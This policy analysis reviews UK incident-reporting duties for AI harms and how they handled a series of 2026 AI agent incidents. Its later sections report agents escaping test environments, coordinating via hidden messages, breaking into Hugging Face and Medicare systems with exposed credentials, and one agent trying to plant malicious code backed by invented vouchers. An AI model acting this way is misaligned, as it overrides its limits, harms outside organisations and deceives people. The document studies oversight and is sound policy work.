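Financial firms already have a general duty, known as Principle 11, to tell the FCA anything about themselves that it would reasonably expect to know. Some were unsure which incidents this covered, and many reported several days after detecting a problem. The FCA, the Bank of England and the PRA (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) therefore agreed common rules. The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) sets out these rules, which start on 18 March 2027. A firm will submit one report through one portal, whichever of the three regulators needs it.

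An operational incident is an event, or a series of linked events, that disrupts a firm's operations and either disrupts a service to customers or other outside users, or compromises their data. The firm must report the incident if it reasonably believes the incident could cause consumers intolerable harm from which they can't easily recover, threaten the soundness of a firm, or damage the stability or integrity of the market. If an AI fraud filter wrongly froze thousands of bank accounts before payday, the bank would almost certainly have to report it.

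The rules exclude near misses, as respondents to the FCA's consultation had asked. The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) gives the example of an unsuccessful attempt to take a firm's systems offline. Firms must still consider whether Principle 11 or another general duty requires them to tell their supervisor about such an event, but they don't have to use the standard form or meet its deadline.

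About 90% of FCA-regulated firms will fill in a short form with ten required questions. Larger or more sensitive firms, including banks and insurers, will complete a longer one in stages and describe the lessons they learned. Neither form has a field for whether AI was involved, though a firm could mention it when describing the incident or giving the cause. Firms must also name any outside supplier where the incident originated. Over 40% of the cyber incidents reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party, so the supplier field may be one of the more useful ones.

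The same package requires banks, insurers and some other firms to submit an annual register of the suppliers they depend on most. The FCA gave suppliers' growing use of AI as one reason for wanting better data. Firms must also look at their suppliers' own suppliers, so the register could show that ten lenders rely on the same AI developer even if they buy from different software companies. This comes closer to showing shared AI risks than anything the other regulators collect through these duties. The register will cover only arrangements whose failure could do serious damage, so a chatbot that answers routine questions might be left out.

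Members of the public can't use the incident forms. They can contact the FCA, or complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles individual disputes.

### Data breaches and workplace injuries

The ICO's rules have the widest reach of the five because nearly every organisation holds personal data. An organisation has 72 hours to report a breach, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, according to the ICO's *Personal data breaches*. But the legal definition of a breach is fairly narrow. The ICO's *What should you do after a cybersecurity incident?* defines it as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it.

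This definition would cover an AI assistant emailing one customer's records to another. It would not cover a model wrongly rating someone as a bad credit risk or a chatbot inventing a criminal conviction, because neither involves a failure of security. Both errors might break other parts of data protection law, such as the requirements for fairness and accuracy, but the organisation would not have to report them as breaches.

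According to its *Glossary of terms*, the ICO sorts breaches into cyber and non-cyber incidents, and then by how they happened. An AI assistant's mistake might therefore appear alongside emails an employee sent to the wrong address. The ICO's *Report a data breach online form* is only for organisations and directs individuals to a complaints tool, which they could use to complain about an unfair automated decision if they knew about it.

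Workplace injuries fall under regulations from 2013 known as RIDDOR. If a warehouse robot breaks a worker's arm, the employer must report it whether or not the robot used AI. On the form, the employer states the kind of accident, such as a fall or contact with moving machinery, and describes what happened. The form has no AI category, so the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would have to search the descriptions for cases in which software was at fault. The employer may not know enough about the robot to mention its software.

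RIDDOR also covers a fixed list of near misses, which it calls dangerous occurrences, including the collapse of lifting equipment and certain explosions. A near miss with an AI-controlled crane would qualify if it matched an entry on the list. Workers and members of the public can't file a RIDDOR report, but they can raise a concern with the HSE.

### Self-driving vehicles

Parliament has already designed an incident regime for one kind of AI, self-driving vehicles. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, companies submit reports, a regulator has powers to punish those companies, and separate inspectors investigate accidents without assigning blame. Most of the Act is due to come into force in late 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, published in March 2026.

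Companies can run pilots before then, but they need a special order that exempts their vehicles from some of the usual rules. The department makes reporting a condition of the order. A company must give notice of a safety-relevant occurrence within 24 hours of learning about it and follow up with a report within 30 days. For suspected cyberattacks, the first notice is due within 72 hours. The company should also give all relevant data to the Vehicle Certification Agency and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency. If it fails to report, the department could revoke the order and end the pilot.

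This is the clearest move by a UK regulator in 2025 or 2026 to record AI incidents as such. The forms don't need a question about AI because every report concerns an automated driving system. The regulator could also act without waiting for the rest of the Act, because a company that wants permission to use public roads has to accept the conditions. The government has less leverage over a developer that can release a new chatbot without permission.

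Once the rest of the Act is in force, ministers will be able to require the company responsible for a self-driving vehicle to collect information and share it with public authorities and private businesses such as insurers. Ministers must specify the purpose of the sharing. The Act also makes it a more serious offence for a company to give false safety information or withhold safety information if someone then dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that accurate information would have warned about.

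The inspectors will be civil servants whose job is to find the causes of incidents and reduce the risk of further harm. They can investigate any event on a road that arises from the presence of an authorised self-driving vehicle and causes damage or could have. They can demand information from anyone, search premises (usually with a warrant), and insist on interviewing a witness before the police do. Obstructing them carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

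The department's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, compares the inspectors to the existing investigators of air, marine and rail accidents. The inspectors' recommendations will not be binding. A pedestrian who has a near miss can tell the police, and ministers can require police forces to pass such reports to the inspectors. The call for evidence does not set out a special form for the public.

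### Whether regulators can share the reports

How freely each regulator can share reports depends on the law under which it collects them. The HSE's position is one of the simpler ones, because health and safety law allows it to give information from compulsory reports to a government department. The MHRA can disclose information about devices for certain purposes, including safety warnings, but must take care with commercially sensitive details.

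The FCA is more restricted because it can't disclose confidential information about a firm without consent unless Treasury regulations allow it, and those regulations specify who may receive it and for what purposes. The Treasury would probably have to amend them before a new AI incident office could receive firms' reports routinely. ICO staff commit an offence if they disclose confidential information about an identifiable person or business without lawful authority, but they may disclose it where the ICO's functions or the public interest require it.

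The strictest limits apply to the self-driving vehicle inspectors. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence for them to disclose information they obtain, or use it for a different purpose, unless legislation authorises this. Ministers can permit particular disclosures by regulation. The department also plans a "data-sharing firewall" to prevent the regulator that punishes companies from obtaining evidence from the inspectors. Giving the inspectors' files to a central AI body that also had enforcement powers would undermine this protection.

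Anonymised totals would be much easier to share. The restrictions on the ICO and the FCA apply mainly to information about identifiable people or firms, so both could probably tell a central body how many AI incidents had been reported to them and what kinds of harm had resulted. They would first have to identify which reports involved AI. Totals would also be little use in an emergency, when officials would need the names of the product and the company.

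Regulators already share some information. A dual-regulated bank's report can go to both the FCA and the PRA, and firms state on the longer finance form which other authorities they have notified. In other cases, an organisation has to report the same information more than once. The ICO warns on one of its breach forms that it will not see what an organisation tells the NCSC about a suspicious website.

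### Four incidents, and who would hear about them

Suppose an AI tool fails to flag a tumour, the radiologist trusts it, and the patient's cancer spreads for six months before another doctor finds it. The manufacturer would probably have to tell the MHRA within 15 days of learning about the case, or 10 if its risk analysis had not anticipated such an error. The hospital might tell the manufacturer, and the patient or a doctor could also report the case directly to the MHRA through a Yellow Card. The incident has a good chance of reaching a regulator with the power to act, provided somebody connects the late diagnosis to the tool.

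A lender's model that discriminates is harder to catch. Suppose it rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from others. This probably wouldn't count as an operational incident under the FCA's definition, because the lender's website works, decisions arrive on time and nobody has stolen any data. The lender would probably have to tell the FCA under Principle 11 if it discovered the bias, but if it never checked, the FCA might not find out. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law, but lenders have no general duty to report discrimination to it. A rejected applicant could complain, but would see only one decision and might assume that their credit history was to blame.

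If a companion chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, whether the company has to tell a regulator could depend on how it describes the product. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression may be a medical device, in which case the company would have to report serious harm to the MHRA, but the same software sold as a friend probably isn't one. The conversation isn't a data breach, and RIDDOR doesn't cover it.

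Ofcom regulates some chatbots under the Online Safety Act 2023, but the Act contains no general duty to report individual cases of self-harm. The teenager's family could complain to Ofcom, which doesn't resolve individual complaints but can use them to decide what to investigate. If the teenager died, a coroner might investigate the chatbot's role and write to the company or the government about preventing further deaths. A regulator might therefore learn about the case after a death, but quite possibly not if the teenager survived.

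The remaining example is an AI agent that leaves its test environment at a frontier developer. If the developer stops it before it reaches anyone else's systems, none of the five sets of duties applies, because nobody has been injured, the agent isn't a medical device or a vehicle, and no personal data or financial service is affected. The developer could tell the AI Security Institute about it voluntarily.

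If the agent broke into a British hospital's computers and read patients' records, the hospital would have to tell the ICO within 72 hours of discovering the breach. The hospital might not know that an AI agent was responsible. The developer would know much more about what the agent had done and whether it was likely to do it again, but would not share the hospital's duty to report. If the agent attacked a bank and failed, the bank would not have to file an incident report under the FCA's new rules, because they exclude near misses.

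### The case for relying on existing regulators

The misread scan shows why sector regulators are worth keeping in any new system. The MHRA can compel a manufacturer to investigate, and its staff understand medical devices and can judge whether the software, the scanner or the radiologist was at fault. A general AI office would struggle to do this for hospitals, and would need quite different expertise for banks and cars.

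Companies also know the existing channels, and may be more willing to speak frankly to a supervisor they deal with every month than to an unfamiliar office. During the FCA's consultation, some financial firms complained that they would have to report the same event under several regimes, and the FCA responded by merging some of those regimes. A separate AI report would recreate that problem if it required the same facts again. It would also give hospitals another form to fill in during an emergency.

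An obvious improvement would be to add two questions to each existing form, on whether AI may have contributed and which product and underlying model were involved. The regulators could do some of this by changing their forms or rules, without a new Act. The answers would be incomplete, since an employer may not know which model its robot uses, but if hundreds of employers answered "don't know", that would be useful information too. The 2025 and 2026 changes to medical device and financial reporting do not appear to have added such questions. The FCA plans to review its new rules in 2029, two years after they start.

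### What they would still miss

The extra questions would not help with the escaped agent or the companion chatbot, because in most versions of those cases nobody has to file a report form. Existing reporting duties depend on a product's purpose or the kind of damage it does, so the developer of a general-purpose model may not have any. If another company builds the model into a medical device or a car, the duty falls on the maker of the device or the company responsible for the car.

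The MHRA expects companies that assemble medical kits to tell a component's maker about any serious incident involving that component, and it may consult on making this a requirement. A similar rule for software would ensure that the developer of a general-purpose model was told when a product using the model missed a tumour, but the government might still not learn which other products used the same model.

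The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, criticised the wider arrangement in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). It concluded that many regulators deal with some AI harms but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", which leaves some people without redress. It also thought developers had too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee called for an AI Bill and a new regulator, which would go well beyond incident reporting. A body could compare regulators' reports without taking over their other work.

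Comparing the reports would require a more consistent format. The deadlines start at different moments. Organisations have 72 hours to report a data breach from when they become aware of it, while most financial firms will have 24 hours from when they decide that an incident is serious enough to report. Near misses count for medical devices and self-driving vehicles, and in listed cases under RIDDOR, but not under the new finance rules. A total of all the reports would mix near misses from some sectors with only serious disruptions from others.

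Regulators can agree on a common format, but it can take a long time. The three finance regulators began consulting in December 2024, and their single form will come into use 27 months later. They cover one industry, and one of the three is part of another, but they still kept separate thresholds to reflect their different objectives. Agreement between the MHRA, the FCA, the ICO and the HSE would presumably be harder.

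Suppose the software that missed the tumour and the lender's biased model both relied on the same general-purpose model, and an update had made that underlying model less reliable. The MHRA might receive a report with a device identifier, and the FCA might receive a note from the lender naming its software supplier. Neither regulator would know that the two cases were connected unless someone asked about the underlying model.

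## Incident reporting as preparation for an AI emergency

Some proposals treat incident reports mainly as an alarm, so that the government can act while the harm is still happening. If a regulator took three months to notice that a tumour detector and a lender's software were failing because of the same AI model, its warning could still prevent a lot of harm, but three months would be far too long if an AI agent were spreading through hospital networks.

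In 2024, Shaffer Shane mentioned using incident reporting to prepare for an AI emergency, and later made it the subject of a second CLTR report, *Preparing for AI security incidents*. CLTR published the report on 30 September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI*, during the governing Labour Party's annual conference.

### The powers CLTR thought were missing

In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, according to Whittaker, CLTR was concerned with events such as the disruption of critical infrastructure or deliberate misuse of AI. TIME, which received the report before publication, also mentions a terrorist attack. Such events are much less likely than a wrongly stopped benefit payment, but CLTR argued that COVID-19 had shown why governments should prepare for unlikely events with very large effects.

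CLTR concluded that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in a crisis of this kind. Shaffer Shane told TIME that ministers who needed action within hours might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything", and doubted that laws from 20 or 50 years ago would be the best ones to use.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is presumably one of those older laws. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* explains that the Act provides the general framework for emergency planning in the UK and includes emergency powers. Ministers can use these powers to make temporary regulations if an emergency threatens serious damage and existing law might not be enough. The government could probably use them to give orders to an AI company's British office. But officials would have to draft the regulations during the crisis, and the engineers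 and servers they needed might be in California. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the government passed a new Act instead of using these powers.

CLTR also called the existing safeguards, which rely heavily on AI companies' voluntary commitments, "imperfect and fragile". A company can abandon a voluntary commitment when keeping it goes against its interests, which is likely in an emergency that might lead to lawsuits. Its lawyers could advise it to say nothing until they know who was at fault. Even a willing company might hesitate to hand over users' conversations unless a law clearly allowed it.

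CLTR's remedy was a preparedness framework modelled on the UK's approach to biological threats, with four objectives:

- anticipation, for which the government would secure information about threats from frontier AI and use it to assess risks and plan for scenarios
- prevention, through proportionate risk management in government and in companies
- preparation, through regular tests of how well the whole of society would respond, with leading AI companies taking part
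- response, for which the government would have strong legal powers to make AI companies act quickly

TIME counted 34 proposals, which CLTR hoped ministers would include in a long-delayed AI bill. One would require AI companies to report serious security incidents to the government. Others would let the government demand information from the companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. CLTR also wanted a national AI security strategy. CLTR's 2024 recommendations would not have required private firms to report anything. A year later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for an AI bill.

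The reporting duty and the emergency powers depend on each other. Without the duty, officials might learn about an attack too late to use the powers. But even if they knew exactly which model the attackers were using, they might only be able to ask its developer to cut them off, unless they had the power to order it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop" as separate gaps.

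A power to restrict access would work best on models that a company runs on its own servers, and would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. It could also cause harm, since a hospital might depend on a model that attackers were also using. This is a good reason for the exercises CLTR wanted, which could help officials find such dependencies before they had to decide whether to restrict access.

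Shaffer Shane presented emergency preparation as an alternative to regulating individual models, which the EU does and the Trump administration dislikes. In the interview with TIME, Shaffer Shane accepted that more dangerous models would then be in wider use than anyone would ideally want. Avoiding such regulation may make the proposals easier for ministers to adopt, but the government would be relying on its emergency response to work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, recommends that governments and developers also act earlier, by fostering strong safety cultures and building security into systems from the start.

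### A regime for national security incidents

A duty to report serious incidents needs a test that a developer's staff can apply at any hour. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, tried to provide one. Ortega works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The proposal addresses governments generally and refers only to "a government agency", but it draws on bills in the US Congress and on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. Most of a British version would need an Act of Parliament.

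The regime would be compulsory, but it would apply only to frontier AI systems after their public release, and only to extreme threats such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over an AI system.

Ortega chose the other industries because their worst accidents or attacks could also kill thousands of people in a short time. A 1975 US study put the upper limit for a nuclear accident at about 3,000 early deaths, roughly the number who died in the attacks of 11 September 2001. In March 2025 Ortega thought public AI systems probably did not yet pose threats on that scale, but OpenAI had raised its cyber and biological risk ratings for its own systems from low to medium within several months. AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence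 update*).

Similar death tolls are a good reason to take AI as seriously as nuclear power, but a weaker reason to copy the nuclear reporting rules, because AI incidents are harder to detect. A reactor's instruments record when its emergency cooling starts, while an AI developer has to find a dangerous conversation among millions of ordinary ones. The two industries are more alike in how reporting could be administered, since both have few enough operators for an agency to know them all and keep their contact details.

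### What a developer prepares, and what it reports

Before releasing a frontier system, the developer would write a national security case, a structured argument that the system does not pose a national security risk. It is based on the safety case, which engineers use to argue that a dangerous system is safe enough to operate.

The main claim might be that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the model can't help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit weaknesses in realistic systems. The developer would need evidence for each narrower claim. For this one, it could ask security novices to look for weaknesses with and without the model, and compare the results.

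Ortega then defines an incident as "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". This is broader than the usual meaning of an AI incident because it doesn't require harm, so it includes near misses and early warnings. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't meaningfully help a non-expert to intercept communications inside critical infrastructure. If it then found the model coaching someone to do this at an electricity substation, it would have to report the event even if the power supply wasn't disrupted.

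Ortega prefers this test to the OECD's definition of a serious hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. For example, a developer might learn that someone plans to use its system to help flood a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. The staff on duty may know too little about water plants to judge how bad the result could be. With a national security case, they could look up the company's claims about such attacks, because its experts would already have done much of the thinking.

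The definition gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, because an event can't weaken a claim they never made. Ortega recognises this and suggests letting the agency review each safety case before release to ensure it includes broad claims such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". That would stop developers from leaving such claims out, but it would bring back some of the vagueness of the OECD's test. Staff would have to decide whether a strange event at a water plant weakened a claim about cyber risk in general, which is not much easier than deciding whether it could plausibly cause serious harm.

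Ortega leaves several other points for later research, including how strong the evidence must be before a claim counts as weakened and who should report incidents involving open-weight models. The most important is probably how actively developers must look for incidents. The reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that barely monitors its system would have little to report.

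Developers would need a national security case only for models they release publicly. Narayan told Parliament that the AI agent incidents of summer 2026 all arose in testing or development environments. An escape during testing might weaken a claim in the case for a model that had already been released, but an unreleased model would not need a case. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use as well.

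### From the first call to new rules

The developer would have to notify the agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The developer could call an emergency line or send a form to an address monitored day and night. The notice would briefly describe the events, their effects and the response so far. In the US, nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of certain organisms from containment.

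The agency would then coordinate any emergency response. After a cyberattack on the electricity grid, it could bring power companies and other parts of government together to restore supplies. After a biological attack, it might help speed up vaccine production. These tasks require authority over, or at least good relations with, many organisations other than the developer.

Ortega's historical examples show how much the speed of this stage can vary. US authorities closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. But after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania took about 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation. A 24-hour deadline would have saved little time there, because the slow part was deciding what to do.

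Once the danger had passed, the agency could investigate why the incident happened. It would have the right to see the developer's documents and records, and to test the model with some access to its internal workings. It could then order all relevant developers, including those not involved in the incident, to change their safety and security procedures.

In Ortega's example, a criminal uses a frontier model to write convincing fraudulent emails to staff at an electricity grid. The developer had claimed that its safeguards would prevent such misuse, so the discovery counts as an incident. The developer blocks the attacker's access and phones the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid's operators, confirms that the attack has not yet happened and passes the attacker's details to the police.

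Twenty days after the first report, the agency begins its investigation. It reads everything the attacker typed and finds a new way to bypass the software that screens requests. It also finds that the developer never tested the model's ability to write such emails. The agency orders this developer, and any others that skipped this testing, to add the threat to their national security cases. Developers must also test future systems against a set of similar methods before release.

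In Britain today, the developer in this example could choose to call the NCSC or AISI. The grid's operator would probably have nothing to report under the current NIS rules, because nobody has disrupted its service. The police might never hear about the attacker unless the developer told them.

The weakest part of Ortega's design may be that one agency both investigates incidents and imposes new requirements. US nuclear regulation works this way, but US aviation has separate bodies for the two roles. The UK also separates them for air accidents and plans to do so for self-driving vehicles. A developer's engineers might be less frank with an agency that could order their employer to rebuild its safeguards. The agency would also need people who can test a frontier model, and Ortega does not discuss where it would find them.

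### Reports for an emergency and reports for learning

A regime could serve both purposes, but the best rules for one are often poor rules for the other.

| Feature | Built for learning | Built for rapid response |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks, so that the reporter can find out what happened | Hours, even if the first report is incomplete |
| Threshold | Low, to reveal patterns among minor failures and near misses | Limited to signs of severe harm, so that duty staff can read every report |
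| Secrecy | Wide publication of lessons, often without names | Full details, including names, for a few people who need them |
| Recipient | Analysts or investigators, preferably separate from enforcement | A duty officer who can reach ministers, security agencies and the company |

The conflict over speed is the easiest to resolve. A developer can send a short notice within a day and a full report later, as companies running pilots of self-driving vehicles already must. The first notice needs to contain only enough information for an official to decide whether to act.

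A single threshold would cause more trouble, because officials watching for emergencies would also have to sort through reports such as thirty complaints about a biased recruitment tool. Ortega's regime avoids this by covering only national security, though it requires very little harm before an incident is reportable. It would include an early sign of a cyberattack but exclude a serious case of discrimination. A government that adopted only this regime would still need another way to learn about most of the incidents in CLTR's 2024 paper.

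Deciding what to keep secret is harder. If the developer in Ortega's example published its report on the first day, other criminals could copy the trick before anyone fixed it. But other developers need the same details to check their own safeguards. The agency could share them privately at first and publish a version once most developers had fixed the problem. Someone would have to decide when that point had been reached, and companies would have an interest in delaying publication.

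The two kinds of report could also go to different bodies. The NCSC would be a natural first contact for an AI cyberattack, and a body that compares reports across sectors could receive the details later. This would work as long as the developer had to make only one call.

### What the government has funded and begun

The government has started to build a response capability without first creating a reporting duty. In September 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the Defence Investment Plan included £115 million for two programmes. One covers AI and biosecurity, and the other will build "a UK Government agentic AI incident response capability" for incidents caused by AI agents. Narayan did not say how the money would be divided, but the response capability will probably receive much less than the full £115 million.

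Narayan presented the money as part of the government's response to the summer's incidents, but the government committed it while Keir Starmer was prime minister. *Fresh funding aimed at UK Armed Forces' transformation*, published by the defence industry's trade body, ADS, quotes Starmer on the plan and describes part of the £115 million as intended to reduce the risks from autonomous AI agents.

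On 12 October the government announced that it was working with the NCSC and AISI on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a major incident of this kind could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments are used to, and dealing with it will require new expertise and capabilities. The government also promised to look at how to identify and report near misses.

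Neither the NCSC nor AISI can order a developer to hand over its logs or suspend a model, so they will have to assume in their plans that the developer will cooperate.

*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in early September that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. According to Computer Weekly, Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, has proposed an emergency power to turn off data centres or AI systems, with support from 11 MPs. The government had not endorsed that proposal.

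Foreign developers would remain a problem even with new powers. A minister could probably have a model blocked in Britain, but an agent running on servers abroad could still attack British systems. The foreign affairs institute Chatham House has suggested that states draft international crisis arrangements in advance and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until they bring the arrangements into force. It also suggested adapting existing arrangements, such as those the Financial Stability Board uses to coordinate between countries in a financial crisis. For an escaped AI agent, the most useful arrangement might be a simple promise among governments that the first to hear from the developer will call the others.

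## Voluntary disclosure and the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against outside people or organisations during tests. UK law did not require any of them to report these events to the government as AI incidents. The content and timing of their disclosures are therefore the best available evidence of how a voluntary system works.

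| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Who heard privately | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare | June | Not stated | Australian government, by email | By October |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face, about 11 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | Law enforcement, Hugging Face, a software supplier | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
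| Anthropic agents | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | By 4 August |
| AISI's cyber test | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | GitHub and others affected | 4 August |

The UK government's public statements leave open whether ministers or AISI heard about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents before everyone else did.

### How the Hugging Face break-in became public

The public first heard about the attack on Hugging Face from the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials, but it did not know who was running the agents. It had already contacted law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face supplied the exact dates of the attack, but Fortune (2026) was still waiting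 for other key dates on 29 July.

OpenAI took roughly ten days to confirm to Hugging Face that its models were responsible for the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's account at a security conference on 5 August suggests that it did not know this for most of that time. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a chronology based on the talk. After Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July OpenAI found that agents had attacked its own systems, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. OpenAI realised that its own agents were to blame only after learning that Hugging Face had already cancelled those credentials because of the break-in.

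OpenAI (2026) published its first account one day later. A legal deadline of 24 hours from discovery, like the one Ortega proposed, would have brought publication forward by a few hours at most. The longer delay came before discovery, when OpenAI failed to notice for about ten days that its agents were attacking another company.

A duty to report near misses might have had more effect. In Willison's chronology, agents in an OpenAI training run started leaving messages for each other in May and later gained indirect access to the internet. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI cancelled the credentials they had used, fixed the flaw and told the supplier of the affected software. The attack on Hugging Face began five days later. If OpenAI had also had to tell AISI about the outage, someone outside the company might have asked what else the agents could reach, though there would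 have been little time to get an answer before the attack.

OpenAI did not mention the outage in its July posts, and outsiders might never have heard about it if the agents had stopped there. By the time OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, Hugging Face had published its own notice and involved law enforcement. The admission is therefore weak evidence that a developer will voluntarily disclose an incident that nobody else has noticed.

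On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It promised to tell the owners directly but did not name the services. If one of those services was British, the owner may know about the access while the government does not.

OpenAI named several organisations it was working with, including the security company CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which would assess the models' behaviour. It did not say it had told any government. A day after the announcement, a UK government spokesperson said that AISI was studying the behaviour and continued to work with OpenAI (Koopman, 2026, *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack*). AISI officials were also looking into whether similar incidents could happen at other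 leading developers. The spokesperson's statement leaves unclear whether OpenAI had warned AISI privately or AISI had learned of the incident from the news.

OpenAI eventually published a good deal, but it decided what to leave out. The US congressman Greg Casar sent the company questions and asked for its logs. OpenAI's reply of 31 August referred to its conference talk, a blog post and the outside assessments. Casar called the reply insufficient, partly because OpenAI had not released the logs. An investigator would need those logs to check the company's account independently, and AISI has no more power to demand them than Casar had.

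### Medicare and Anthropic

In June, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia found out from an email, according to an earlier Bot Mutiny article linked in the site's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (2026). In a speech in October, Narayan said that as far as the Australian government knew, the agent had not accessed any personal medical records. He thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that something would breach Britain's cyber defences.

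The Medicare case is the incident that might worry a British minister most, because the victim was a government. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to enter the restricted part of the portal. If an agent did the same to a British public body and the body's security staff missed it, the government would rely on the developer to notice and send a similar email.

The British accounts contain much less about Anthropic. By 4 August the company had revealed that its agents had left a testing environment and reached other organisations, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. Narayan later included Anthropic among the organisations that had reported incidents, but gave no dates and did not describe its incidents separately. The ICO said it was aware of the recent hacking incidents and monitoring developments. It already had regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic as their data protection supervisor,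 but did not say whether either company had reported anything to it.

### AISI's own incident

AISI compared seven models in a cyber security test in which agents were supposed to break into a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents also acted against real people or organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, so this was largely a near miss, although AISI admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

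AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the fourth day. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI published its report a week later, on 4 August according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to notify the users concerned.

AISI did not say when it told ministers. It is part of the government, so they may well have heard within hours. But the government had announced DSIT's abolition only a week before the alarm, and it is not obvious which minister AISI would have told.

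In the report, AISI is fairly frank about its own mistakes. It had given the agents open internet access because the risk seemed acceptable with earlier models, and it did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that they appeared to the agents to be impossible within the intended limits. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, made changes with the NCSC's support, and resumed most of its testing around the end of September (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). An organisation that only had to complete a statutory form might have published less.

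OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment, whereas AISI had deliberately let its agents use the internet. Lowenstein Sandler warned that treating the summer's incidents alike would lead to the wrong remedies. The difference also matters for reporting rules. A duty to report escapes from test environments would cover the Hugging Face break-in but miss AISI's incident. A duty to report unauthorised actions against outsiders would cover both, but might miss the July outage inside OpenAI, which was probably the most useful warning of the summer.

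### What ministers told Parliament

Narayan gave Parliament the government's explanation on 7 September, nearly seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement. People had set the agents a task and left them to work on it for hours or days, and the agents had chosen methods nobody had expected. In one case hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days. Some agents had tried to persuade real people to do things for them.

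Narayan attributed the incidents mainly to weak controls. Some organisations had deliberately reduced their safeguards for testing, or had set tasks that the agents could not complete as instructed. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and kept acting as if they were in one after they reached the real internet. He thought existing security practice, combined with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented all the incidents.

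Narayan also told Parliament that the organisations affected had all met the cyber security standards in their own countries. If he meant the victims, his statement supports putting duties on developers, because they could have prevented the incidents and the victims had already done what the rules required. Yet the remedies he listed were mostly better guidance, stronger cyber defences and possible changes to the standards for securing autonomous systems. He did not mention a duty to report incidents or say when the government had learned about each one.

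Onwurah had asked about reporting three days earlier, in her letter on behalf of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. She also asked what the incident at Hugging Face meant for the UK's approach to AI safety, and how confident the government was in the tests developers run before release. She wanted a reply by 18 September and intended to publish it.

The science minister replied on that date, but answered only the letter's questions about ARIA, a government agency that funds research (McDonald, 2026). Onwurah had also raised concerns about Matt Clifford, who was taking a job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA. McDonald wrote that the AI minister would respond separately on safety, but neither Narayan nor the committee appears to have published that response by early December.

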